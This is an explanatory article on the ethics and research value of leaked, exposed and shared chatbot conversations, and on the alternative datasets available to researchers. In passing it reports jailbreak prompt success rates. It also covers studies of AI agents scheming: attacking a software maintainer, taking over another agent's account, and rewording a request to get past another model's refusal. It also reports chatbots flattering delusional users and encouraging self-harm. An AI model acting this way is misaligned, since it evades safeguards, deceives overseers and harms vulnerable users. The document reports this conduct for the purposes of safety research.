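# The ethics and value of leaked chatbot conversations for AI safety research

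## What are leaked chatbot conversations, and how do they become public?

Leaked chatbot conversations are exchanges with AI chatbots that outsiders can read, though the users never intended them to. Hackers steal some of them. Others become public because a company left a database open, or because a user sent a friend a link that Google later listed in its search results. A single leak can contain hundreds of millions of messages.

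Leaked transcripts matter to AI safety research, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, because they show how a system behaves with real users rather than in tests. AI companies hold almost all such records, known as deployment data, so a large set of private chats that appears online gives outside researchers a rare look at ordinary use. But the people in the chats did not agree to take part in a study, so researchers need to decide whether it is acceptable to study the chats before reading them. The answer depends partly on how the chats became public.

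### Hacks

Hacked data is data taken by breaking into a computer system. In September 2024 a hacker stole data from Muah.AI, a website that offers "AI girlfriends". Have I Been Pwned is a register where people can check whether a breach included their email address. Its entry *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024) lists 1.9 million email addresses among the stolen data, along with the prompts (typed instructions) that users wrote to generate images.

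404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reports how a hacker broke into an "AI girlfriend" site. The hacker described the site as "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together" and soon found vulnerabilities by poking around. After seeing what the database held, the hacker contacted the press. The database linked prompts to email addresses, many of which seemed to be personal accounts under real names, so anyone with the file could often tell who had typed what.

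In February 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported another breach, in which a hacker posted more than 34 million lines of conversation from OmniGPT, a service that offers access to several companies' models, on a hacking forum. The post also contained 30,000 email addresses and phone numbers. In April 2026, a breach of another companion site, My Lovely AI, affected over 100,000 users, according to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*. Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* reports that the stolen material included 113,000 explicit prompts, many of them linked to user IDs.

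### Unprotected stores

Chatbot conversations often leak without a break-in because a company or a user left them open to outsiders by mistake. Data left open this way is called exposed data, and the largest chatbot leaks have involved it.

In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, announced that they had found 17.6 million files belonging to 302.ai in a storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud that anyone could open. 302.ai is an intermediary that customers use to reach ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that more than 144,000 of the files were chat logs containing the user's prompts, the model's answers, the name of the model, the time and the cost. This format is close to ideal for studying AI failures because it preserves both sides of the exchange and identifies the model. Some logs also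 held birth dates, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no sign that criminals had copied any files. The files went offline after its researchers contacted the company.

Some of the logs came from a customer-support chatbot that a sex doll manufacturer ran through 302.ai. The customers who wrote to it may never have heard of the company that stored their messages.

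The line between an open database and a hack is not always clear. Early in 2026 a security researcher who goes by Harry accessed the database of Chat & Ask AI, an app with more than 50 million users that passes their questions on to other companies' models. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) and 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* both give Harry's figures of 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The developers had misconfigured Google Firebase, where the app stored its data, so anyone could easily become an "authenticated" user and read the storage behind the app. But an outsider still had to obtain that status before reading anything. Harry then extracted and analysed a million messages from 60,000 users, which went further than confirming that the database was open.

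### Share links and the ChatGPT episode

A share link is a web address that a chatbot creates so a user can show a conversation to others. The best-documented leak through such links involved ChatGPT in July and August 2025.

When a user pressed "Share" on a conversation, ChatGPT created a web page holding the transcript. Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* suggested that users might do this to send the conversation to a friend over WhatsApp or to keep the address for later. A window titled "Public link created" showed the address and an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the words "Allows it to be shown in web searches" underneath. Strangers could not guess the address, but anyone who received it could open the page. Ticking the box also let search engines list the page.

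Search engines crawl the web, which means their software visits open pages and stores what it finds in an index. Website owners can keep pages out of the index, and OpenAI did this for shared ChatGPT conversations unless the user had ticked the box. Once Google had indexed these chats, anyone could find them by limiting a search to the part of the web address that all shared chats had in common. Fast Company did this at the end of July and found nearly 4,500 conversations, but warned that the true number was probably higher.

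*OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reported that OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear". Within days, OpenAI removed the box and said it was working to get the listed chats out of search engines. *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* (Goodwin) printed the company's full statement, which described the option as a "short-lived experiment" that had created too many chances for people to share things by accident.

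In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains how users could misread the checkbox. They had to know that a web address can be both secret and public, that "web searches" meant other people's searches on Google rather than a private search inside ChatGPT, and that websites decide which of their pages search engines may list. Many people also click through any question that stands between them and their goal. Willison's best point is that hardly anybody wants a private chat on Google, so a sensible reader could conclude that the box must mean something else. Several commenters under Slashdot's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* disagreed, holding that people who set a chat to public had made a choice. Whether ticking the box amounts to consent to research is a separate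 question, because neither the label nor the line under it mentioned research.

By the time OpenAI acted, a researcher had automatically copied nearly 100,000 of the indexed chats, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. OpenAI did not dispute the number. Google removed most of its listings fairly quickly, but Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave were still returning results when the security company Bitdefender published *OpenAI Pulls ‘Make Chat Discoverable’ Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy*.

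Much the same thing happened in the same month to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. Pressing "share" published the chat on Grok's website, where search engines could find it. Users had no box to tick and saw no warning. Two people whom Forbes traced from their chats had not known the chats were public.

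TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* describes how, in July 2026, Reddit users showed how to find at least 200 shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude in search results. Claude's sharing window told users that "anyone with the link" could view the chat, but gave no clear warning about search engines. Anthropic said that users control what they share, and that the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". It then blocked search engines from listing the pages, which it could have done from the start. The same thing had happened to two competitors a year earlier. By the time Anthropic blocked the pages, many of the chats were already circulating.

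### Copies in the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive is a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, and its Wayback Machine lets anyone read a page as it stood on an earlier date. Removing a page from Google does not remove these copies. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), an investigation with the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur, found 110,000 complete ChatGPT conversations there on the day that OpenAI had nearly 50,000 removed from Google's index. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told the investigators that OpenAI had not asked the archive to remove the pages, and that the archive would probably have agreed to such a request. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported a higher total, which included conversations with other chatbots.

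Digital Digging wrote that these users had made their chats public "only by clicking Share", and did not mention the box that made a chat searchable. If the archive's software saved shared pages whether or not the user had ticked that box, the collection includes chats from people who saw the option and left it unticked. That would make the archived chats a worse case than the indexed ones.

In August 2025, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 shared conversations with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for their academic study *Chatbot Confessions* (2026). Search engines had indexed the conversations and web archives had preserved them. The researchers wanted to know how much private information people disclose, so they kept what the users had written and deleted the chatbots' answers, which a safety researcher would also need.

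### Flows that users never see

Some conversations reach outsiders without appearing on a public page. Many chatbot sites carry trackers, small programs from advertising and analytics companies that record what visitors do. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026, 25 of them general-purpose and the rest for health, law or education. They opened accounts, typed prepared questions, such as a request for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and recorded everything the browser sent. Trackers received conversation titles on 21 sites and the user's prompts word for word on nine.

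The titles leak because a chatbot site typically summarises the user's question in a short title and displays it as the title of the page. Tracking programs read page titles everywhere, because on a shop's website the title shows which product the visitor looked at. On a chatbot site, they collect titles such as "Dentist recommendation" or something far more personal. Of the 13 general-purpose sites where conversational content reached trackers, 11 also passed on the user's email address.

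Conversations can also be stolen without anyone noticing. Between July and November 2026, the cybersecurity company Dragos planted unique web links and passwords in about two million prompts, then watched for anyone using them, since only a person or program that had read the prompt could know them. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this exposed attackers inside three companies that run AI models for others. None of the three had noticed. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, and the attackers almost certainly copied those too. Some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which is supposed to mean that nobody stores the prompt. Dragos also found sellers on an AI marketplace who offered the lowest prices and logged what customers sent them.

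Bekos and colleagues and the Dragos team planted their own text and tracked where it went. Their work shows that a leak can be studied without reading strangers' conversations.

### Why the route matters

| Route | Case | Who made the chats readable | Break-in? | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | Muah.AI, September 2024: 1.9 million email addresses, with prompts | An intruder | Yes | Used the service |
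| Unprotected store | 302.ai, October 2026: over 144,000 chat logs | The company, probably by accident | No | Used the service, or a business that relied on it |
| Indexed share link | ChatGPT, July and August 2025: nearly 100,000 chats | The user, through an option that OpenAI designed | No | Pressed "Share" and ticked a box |
| Archived share link | Internet Archive, 2025: over 130,000 chats | The user, with the archive keeping a copy | No | Pressed "Share" |

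Muah.AI's users did nothing to expose their conversations beyond using the service, and a criminal stole them. A researcher who works with the stolen file benefits from a crime against the people in it, and has to ask whether that makes the researcher complicit. The 302.ai logs raise less of this worry. The company was careless and may have breached data protection law, but Cybernews found no evidence of a theft that a study would reward. Users who created share links did so deliberately, so the dispute there is about what that choice meant.

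How a chat became public reveals very little about how badly a study could hurt someone. That harm depends on what the chat contains and who can work out whose it is. A home address or an account of abuse does the same damage in the wrong hands whether it came from a hacker's forum or a Google search. The law and the user's own actions do bear on complicity and consent. Breaking into a computer, for example, is a crime in most countries, while a search engine that lists an open page doesn't break into anything. But this difference doesn't by itself make indexed chats safe to study.

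The computer security paper *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas et al., 2017) uses "illicit origin" to describe data obtained through an exploited vulnerability, an unintended disclosure or an unauthorised leak. The Muah.AI chats got out through an exploited vulnerability and the 302.ai chats through an unintended disclosure. An employee passing chat logs to a journalist without permission would be an unauthorised leak. "Illicit" describes how the data got out, and a researcher who downloads it later may have broken no law. Share links fit the definition awkwardly, because the user meant to show the chat to a friend but not to make it public.

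### Consent, ethics boards and the Menlo Report

Research on people normally starts with informed consent, which means that participants freely agree to take part after learning what the study involves. At most universities, a committee called an ethics board reviews the research before it starts, checking how the researchers will obtain consent and what risks participants run. In the United States this committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB, and elsewhere it is usually called a research ethics committee. A board can sometimes grant a consent waiver, which lets researchers study people's data without asking them, under set conditions. Leaked conversations are hard to fit into this system because the data exists before the study does, and the researcher often cannot reach the people in it.

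The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, is the best-known attempt to adapt research ethics to computers and networks, where one study can affect thousands of people the researchers never meet. The report is guidance, not law. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of ethics for research on people, and adds a fourth.

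Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, which is the basis of informed consent, and giving extra protection to those less able to decide. That protection is hard to provide with leaked chats, because some of the writers will be children or people in a mental health crisis, and the file may not show which ones.

Under the principle of beneficence, researchers should avoid doing harm, weigh a study's probable benefits against its probable harms, and reduce the harms where they can. With leaked conversations, the benefit might be discovering that a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The most likely harm is that somebody recognises a user.

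Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. Researchers should not select people merely because they are easily available, and availability is what distinguishes the users of a badly secured companion site from other chatbot users.

The Menlo Report added the principle of respect for law and public interest, which requires researchers to find out which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and take responsibility for their actions. Openness can conflict with beneficence when describing the method would show readers how to find private chats. Digital Digging faced this conflict in 2025. It published its findings but withheld the archive addresses, and shared the full technical analysis only with its members.

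## What can outsiders learn about AI failures without leaked data?

Anyone who wants to study leaked conversations has to explain why other data is not enough. AI companies rarely share their deployment data, but outsiders have other sources. Researchers have published more than four million conversations whose users agreed to publication. People who believe a chatbot harmed them have given researchers their logs, others post examples of AI misbehaviour on social media, and the companies publish statistics about their users. How well these sources replace a leak depends on the kind of failure a researcher is looking for.

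### Free chatbots in exchange for logs

In 2023 researchers could offer people free use of a good chatbot in exchange for their conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two free chatbots that passed messages on to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and neither required an account. Before typing anything, users had to accept an agreement about the collection, use and publication of their data. A second window asked them to confirm that their data "may be published or shared". Between April 2023 and May 2024 the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. They used automated tools to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced each internet address with a code.

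Dated conversations with real users can show things that a laboratory test cannot. Zhao and colleagues checked every message with software that detects insults, threats and sexual content. In April and May 2023 it flagged a larger share of the chatbot's messages than of the users'. After OpenAI updated its models on 27 June, the chatbot's share fell sharply and kept falling. The team also counted jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Many were exact copies of texts circulating online. The best known, "Do Anything Now", came from 531 users and drew a flagged answer 16% of the time, while a prompt that only 45 people used drew one 71% of the time. A tester could have measured those rates, but not how many people were trying each prompt.

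Counts of toxic messages depend heavily on the detection software. Zhao and colleagues used two tools. At least one flagged 10.5% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. When the team checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so either tool alone would have missed many toxic messages.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* through a similar exchange, offering free access to 25 models on their website. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side, and agreed to the release of their conversations by accepting the terms of use. The team published a million conversations held between April and August 2023 and deliberately left the unsafe ones in. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations, and the team found harmful ones it had missed. They then tested 50 jailbreak attempts from the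 logs on several models. The attempts succeeded 16% of the time against Meta's Llama 2, 34% against GPT-4 and 74% against Alpaca, an open model without safety training.

The people who took these offers were unusual. Zheng and colleagues write that most of their visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. Nearly half of the conversations were with one open model, Vicuna-13B, and only about 7,300 were with GPT-4. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which analyses 777,453 of the English conversations, describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, often opening with adversarial or explicit prompts. This makes them good evidence of how models respond to people who are trying to make them fail, but a poor guide to how often ordinary users come to harm.

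WildChat was meant to come closer to ordinary use, but Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that it is also skewed. They compared it with the logs of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among Copilot users active on ten days or fewer, 5.1% of conversations concerned programming and 3.5% creative writing, compared with 14.5% and 21.6% among equivalent WildChat users. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Outsiders could not have made this comparison because it required Microsoft's logs, which the company cannot release.

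Zhao and colleagues suspected two causes of bias. They hosted the chatbot on a site for developers, and people shared its address on Reddit forums, so developers and users of those forums may be overrepresented. Its anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. One of their two tools labeled as sexual 88.5% of the user messages it flagged. The consent screen probably has the opposite effect, because someone about to describe an abusive partner has good reason to leave a chatbot that has just asked permission to publish everything. This is self-selection bias, the distortion that arises when people decide for themselves what enters a sample, and a larger dataset does not remove it.

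The team has since extended WildChat to the end of July 2025, but the additions are harder to use. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later data, which came from automated prompts built on identical templates, and based their main analysis on conversations before September 2024. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M*, the open version holds 3,199,860 of the 4,743,336 conversations, because the team removed those with messages that software had flagged as toxic. The missing conversations, nearly a third of the collection, are the ones a study of harmful answers would need most. *WildChat 4.8M Full* restores most of them, but access is restricted.

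### Failures that nobody complains about

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used 100,000 existing English conversations from WildChat to study how often an AI fails without the user giving any sign of it. They excluded immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial or explicit. Three AI models first marked each conversation for signals, such as a user expressing frustration or the AI acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a report of those signals, but not the conversation itself, and judged whether the exchange had failed and whether the user had shown it.

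By this measure, 63% of the conversations failed. Of the failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. In the most common pattern, the user left. In others, the AI pursued a different goal from the one the user had in mind, or gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. If these figures are roughly right, a company that relies on complaints will miss most failures.

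These figures are uncertain for several reasons. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and had no later message in which to object, so a failure there almost inevitably counts as invisible. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Leaving is also ambiguous, since people leave after good answers too. The reported 94% agreement is between two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reading the same report of signals. When both read the conversations instead, they agreed 86% of the time.

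The failures also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date. To estimate how newer models would do, Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 single-message prompts from WildChat to four models, the latest from early 2026. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. This is real progress, though Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the four models. Potts and Sudhof had argued that their judge was reliable because it was far more capable than the models it graded, and that argument does not apply when it grades its peers. The test also cannot show whether a newer model goes wrong on the fortieth message, because nobody knows how the user would have replied to its earlier answers.

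They resorted to this simulation because they knew of no public conversations recent enough. Even ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats, ends in October 2025. Another dataset, *sharetrawl*, extends ShareChat, and its maintainers say that public collections run 6 to 12 months behind live traffic. In September 2026, *sharetrawl* held 244,484 conversations, including ones with toxic answers, and was growing weekly. But it also consists of shared chats, so using it to get newer data reopens the dispute over what users meant when they pressed "Share".

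### Donated conversations

In data donation, users knowingly give researchers their own chat records. These can include conversations that no free chatbot would attract, among them some of the most serious failures known. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. Some participants came through a survey, others through a support group called the Human Line Project, and some had already told their stories to journalists. An ethics board approved the study, and the team is not releasing the full logs.

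The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers read samples, drew up 53 codes (labels for what a message does), and narrowed them to 28. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. On a test set of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human readers 78% of the time. It did much worse on some codes, so the percentages for individual codes are less certain than they look.

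In the logs, chatbots flattered people who were losing touch with reality. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered the user or endorsed the user's ideas. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues call this a correlation, since a user who is falling in love with a chatbot would probably keep talking anyway.

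The chatbot's responses to people in crisis are the most alarming part. One of the 19 users died by suicide. Two researchers checked every message that the software had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives the rate at which it encouraged violence as a third in one place and 17% in another, but the 17% may be the discouragement rate, reported by mistake.

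A study like this can show that something happens and how it unfolds, but not how often, and Moore and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They excluded logs without signs of delusion, so it means little that every participant misjudged whether the chatbot was sentient. They also had no comparison group. GPT-4o may have told millions of contented users that their ideas were important, in which case flattery alone would not explain what happened to these 19. To find out, a researcher would need ordinary conversations with the same model from the same months. Moore and colleagues ask companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful events, along with borderline cases that did not end in reported harm.

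Donation could also work on a larger scale. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) presents a browser extension that lets people contribute their chats from most chatbot sites. Users can rate each answer and delete any conversation before it leaves their computer. Deletion protects donors, but it makes failures harder to count because people will tend to remove whatever is embarrassing. Donors also have to notice a failure before they can report it. Someone who still believes a chatbot's confident wrong answer about a medicine has no reason to volunteer the chat as an example of harm.

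### Failures that users publish themselves

Some users post AI failures online as soon as they see them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London used such posts to look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI's users or developers want. Most evidence of scheming comes from experiments, and critics object that experimenters often build situations that encourage it. The three researchers wanted cases from everyday use.

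Researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from X, formerly Twitter, that mentioned AI alongside misbehaviour or a shocked reaction and contained an image or a share link. A cheap AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. These were only posts that had passed a filter designed to let doubtful cases through, though the paper's abstract calls them "transcripts". Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

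In one incident, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. Another agent lost access to a Discord chat server and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. In a third case, Claude asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video, and Gemini refused. Claude then reworded the request as a service for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Cases like these show that such behaviour also occurs outside contrived experiments. However, 516 of the 698 incidents got the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility, and many could be plain malfunctions.

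The monthly count of incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose only by a factor of 1.7, so more discussion of scheming does not fully explain the increase. But companies released several new AI agents in those months, and wider use would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations without knowing how many interactions had no incident.

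Reports that users post publicly depend on those users noticing what the AI did, which is a particular weakness in a study of covert behaviour. If an agent hides its actions successfully, its user has nothing to post. The method therefore finds clumsy deceptions and those that the AI later admitted, and the count could fall because AIs have become better at deceiving. Users who do notice may also keep quiet because their employer forbids them to share company work.

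*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) used public conversations, so it did not depend on anyone reporting a failure. On X, people can bring the chatbot Grok into a public discussion by mentioning its account. The researchers collected 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 such discussions between March and October 2025. People often asked Grok to settle political arguments, for example by choosing between candidates for the Nigerian presidency. Software flagged only 0.09% of Grok's replies as toxic. The researchers read all 366 flagged replies and found that users had usually got them by asking Grok to play a character or by swearing at it until it swore back.

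That rate can't be compared with the higher one from WildChat, where the same detection tool flagged 3.9% of the chatbot's messages, because the two teams set different thresholds for what counted as toxic. Migliarini and colleagues also warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they collected the data. Later researchers may lose more posts, because the team published only the posts' identification numbers and the text has to be downloaded from X. If someone deletes a post, it disappears from the dataset too. This lets people withdraw their posts from later research, which they can't do once a leak has been copied. Researchers can also learn little about private use from public posts, since few people would discuss a suicidal thought with Grok in front of strangers.

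### What the companies publish about their own logs

AI companies have the full record of chats, and some have built ways to study it without staff reading private conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can be extracted from such systems, describes Clio, the one Anthropic uses. An AI model writes a short summary of what the user wanted in each chat, with instructions to omit personal details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few chats or users, for instance fewer than 50 chats. A second model then grades the description of each remaining group from 1, if it contains names or locations, to 5, if it is entirely general.

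*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's paper on its system for summarizing user conversations, acknowledges two remaining privacy risks. Personal details could get through if safeguards at several stages fail together, and a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic says it audits these protections regularly, so the company that holds the data also checks its own safeguards.

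OpenAI worked with researchers from Harvard and Duke on a similar study, which United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises. AI models classified more than a million conversations after personal information had been removed. No person read the originals, and researchers could get results only for groups of at least 100 users. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one in July 2025.

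Figures like these fill the largest gap in outsiders' evidence because they describe the whole population of users, not just volunteers. Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison shows how useful that can be. But the minimum group sizes that protect users' privacy also hide rare events. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study would be too few to appear in OpenAI's results. OpenAI also left out users under 18, people who were not logged in, and business and education accounts, so its results don't show how ChatGPT responds to children.

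Outsiders cannot check the results either. The good-to-bad ratio, for example, measures user satisfaction. If satisfaction is judged by how users react, the invisible failures that Potts and Sudhof describe would count as successes. An independent researcher could settle this by grading a sample of the same conversations, but only the company can supply them. Moore and colleagues recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about any proportion based on an AI's labels, because users may use euphemisms for suicide and software can mistake role-play for a real confession. Even if the company acts in good faith, the public has to trust its count of its own product's failures, and the company chooses which counts to publish.

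### Legal routes to company data

European law gives researchers a right to some company data, but it is not well suited to chatbots. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. They cover only services that the European Commission has designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must also concern systemic risks, such as threats to public health or to children.

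The Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private chat with an AI does not do. Grok's public replies are easier to bring under the Act because X is a designated platform. ChatGPT can also search the web, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of that feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But a right to data from a search engine might not cover conversations in which ChatGPT didn't search the web, and these make up most of the conversations that worry Moore and colleagues.

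Other proposals would protect researchers without giving them data. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of use can forbid tests that reveal a model's flaws, so researchers who run them risk losing their accounts or being sued. They asked companies to promise not to sue over good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend the accounts of people doing it (a technical safe harbour). With both promises, a researcher could pose as a suicidal teenager and publish the chatbot's answers. But these protections would cover only tests that researchers run themselves. They would not give researchers access to real teenagers' conversations, or protect someone who downloaded stolen ones.

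A court has forced OpenAI to hand real conversations to outsiders, though not for safety research. In November 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs to the New York Times and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and said that almost none of the chats were relevant to the case. A district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. The logs are a random sample of two years of consumer use, which is close to what safety researchers lack. But a court order keeps the logs confidential, and the publishers' lawyers and experts may use them only for the lawsuit. The case shows that a company can produce such a sample, and that a court may consider de-identification and restricted access adequate protection for users who were not asked for consent.

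### The questions that remain

Above all, outsiders cannot work out how common serious failures are. If people send ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day and 1.9% concern relationships and personal reflection, that is about 47 million messages. If the chatbot answered one in 10,000 of them dangerously, it would give about 4,700 dangerous answers a day, compared with about 47 at a rate of one in a million. Outsiders can hardly tell which rate is closer to the truth from the evidence they have. Donated logs and posts on X contain failures without the ordinary conversations around them. WildChat does include ordinary conversations, but its users are unusual. A leaked database could supply both failures and ordinary conversations if it covered every user of a service, but a collection of share links could not, because users choose which chats to share.

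Public datasets also contain few long conversations. WildChat's conversations average 2.5 exchanges, and fewer than 4% go beyond ten. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. Outsiders have no public data for studying whether a current model's safeguards weaken over such a relationship, or in what share of users. None of the collections described here comes from a companion app such as Muah.AI, which is designed for long, intimate conversations.

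Children are nearly absent too. OpenAI's study excluded them, WildChat did not collect users' ages, and the few participants in the delusion study who gave their ages were between 30 and 55. Leaked files almost certainly contain children's conversations, so they are more informative about children and much more dangerous to handle.

Finally, outsiders cannot test whether a company's repairs help real users. When a company announces that its chatbot now responds better to people in crisis, researchers can send it invented messages and read the replies, but to see whether users fare better, they would need users' conversations from before and after the change. A leak could provide those only if it happened to cover the right months.

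A leaked log records only the chat, so a researcher might find dangerous advice in it without learning whether the user followed it. Moore and colleagues could compare several of their logs with interviews and news reports because they knew who the users were or could reach them through someone who did. To find out what happened after a leaked chat, a researcher would have to identify and contact the user, which is among the harms a careful study would try to prevent.

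## What have exposed conversations shown, and how far can the findings be trusted?

Most published findings about exposed conversations come from one collection of ChatGPT chats, which the Internet Archive saved after users created share links for them. Journalists and academics have found serious AI failures in these chats, including conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged a user's delusions. They have also published percentages, but these are much weaker evidence because users chose which chats to share.

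### One archive, several studies

In the summer of 2025 Henk van Ess, who runs Digital Digging, used targeted web searches to find 512 shared ChatGPT conversations. Singh (2025), in *How to end your career with ChatGPT*, reports that about one in five contained information that should have stayed confidential, such as a chief executive's plans for a merger. Targeted searches tend to turn up whatever the searcher is looking for, so this figure is weak evidence about shared chats in general. Digital Digging also examined the set of 110,000 archived chats and found most of them harmless.

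The Washington Post used a list that van Ess compiled to download 93,268 chats from the Internet Archive. In November 2025 it published an analysis of 47,000 of them. People coded some of these chats, and AI models coded others. The Wall Street Journal had published its own analysis in August. Slashdot reports that the Journal worked from 96,000 ChatGPT transcripts that users shared between May 2023 and August 2025.

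The main academic collection is ShareChat, for which Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (*SHARECHAT*, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They searched the Wayback Machine for web addresses in the format each chatbot uses for shared chats. An automated browser then opened each page and saved the messages, along with extras such as cited sources, timestamps and the reasoning text that some chatbots display. ChatGPT accounts for 102,740 conversations and Claude for only 946.

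Yan and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, then published the conversations for non-commercial research under terms that forbid identifying the users. An ethics board approved the collection. They justified this in their ethics statement by saying that users had "voluntarily generated and shared" the links and that the team had bypassed no login. Mollaeefar and colleagues collected the same kind of pages, but they took the public backlash against indexed chats as a sign that users had not understood what sharing meant. They therefore treated the chats as confidential, published no text from them and planned to delete everything after publication. This protects users better, but it will prevent anyone from checking the results against the original chats. Other researchers have already reused Yan and colleagues' dataset, ShareChat.

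These studies probably include many of the same chats. The ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat run from May 2023 to August 2025, exactly the same period as the Journal's. Mollaeefar and colleagues found 102,683 ChatGPT links, almost the same as the number of ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat. When two of the studies report the same pattern, the second report may therefore add little evidence.

### Sycophancy and delusions

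Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* reports that the Post counted about 17,500 ChatGPT answers that opened with "yes", "correct" or something similar, roughly ten times as many as opened with "no" or "wrong".

That ratio does not measure sycophancy, because people ask many questions to which the right answer is yes. If users were right ten times as often as they were wrong, an honest chatbot would produce the same ratio. To measure sycophancy, the Post would have had to pick out the messages in which users said something false and count how often ChatGPT agreed.

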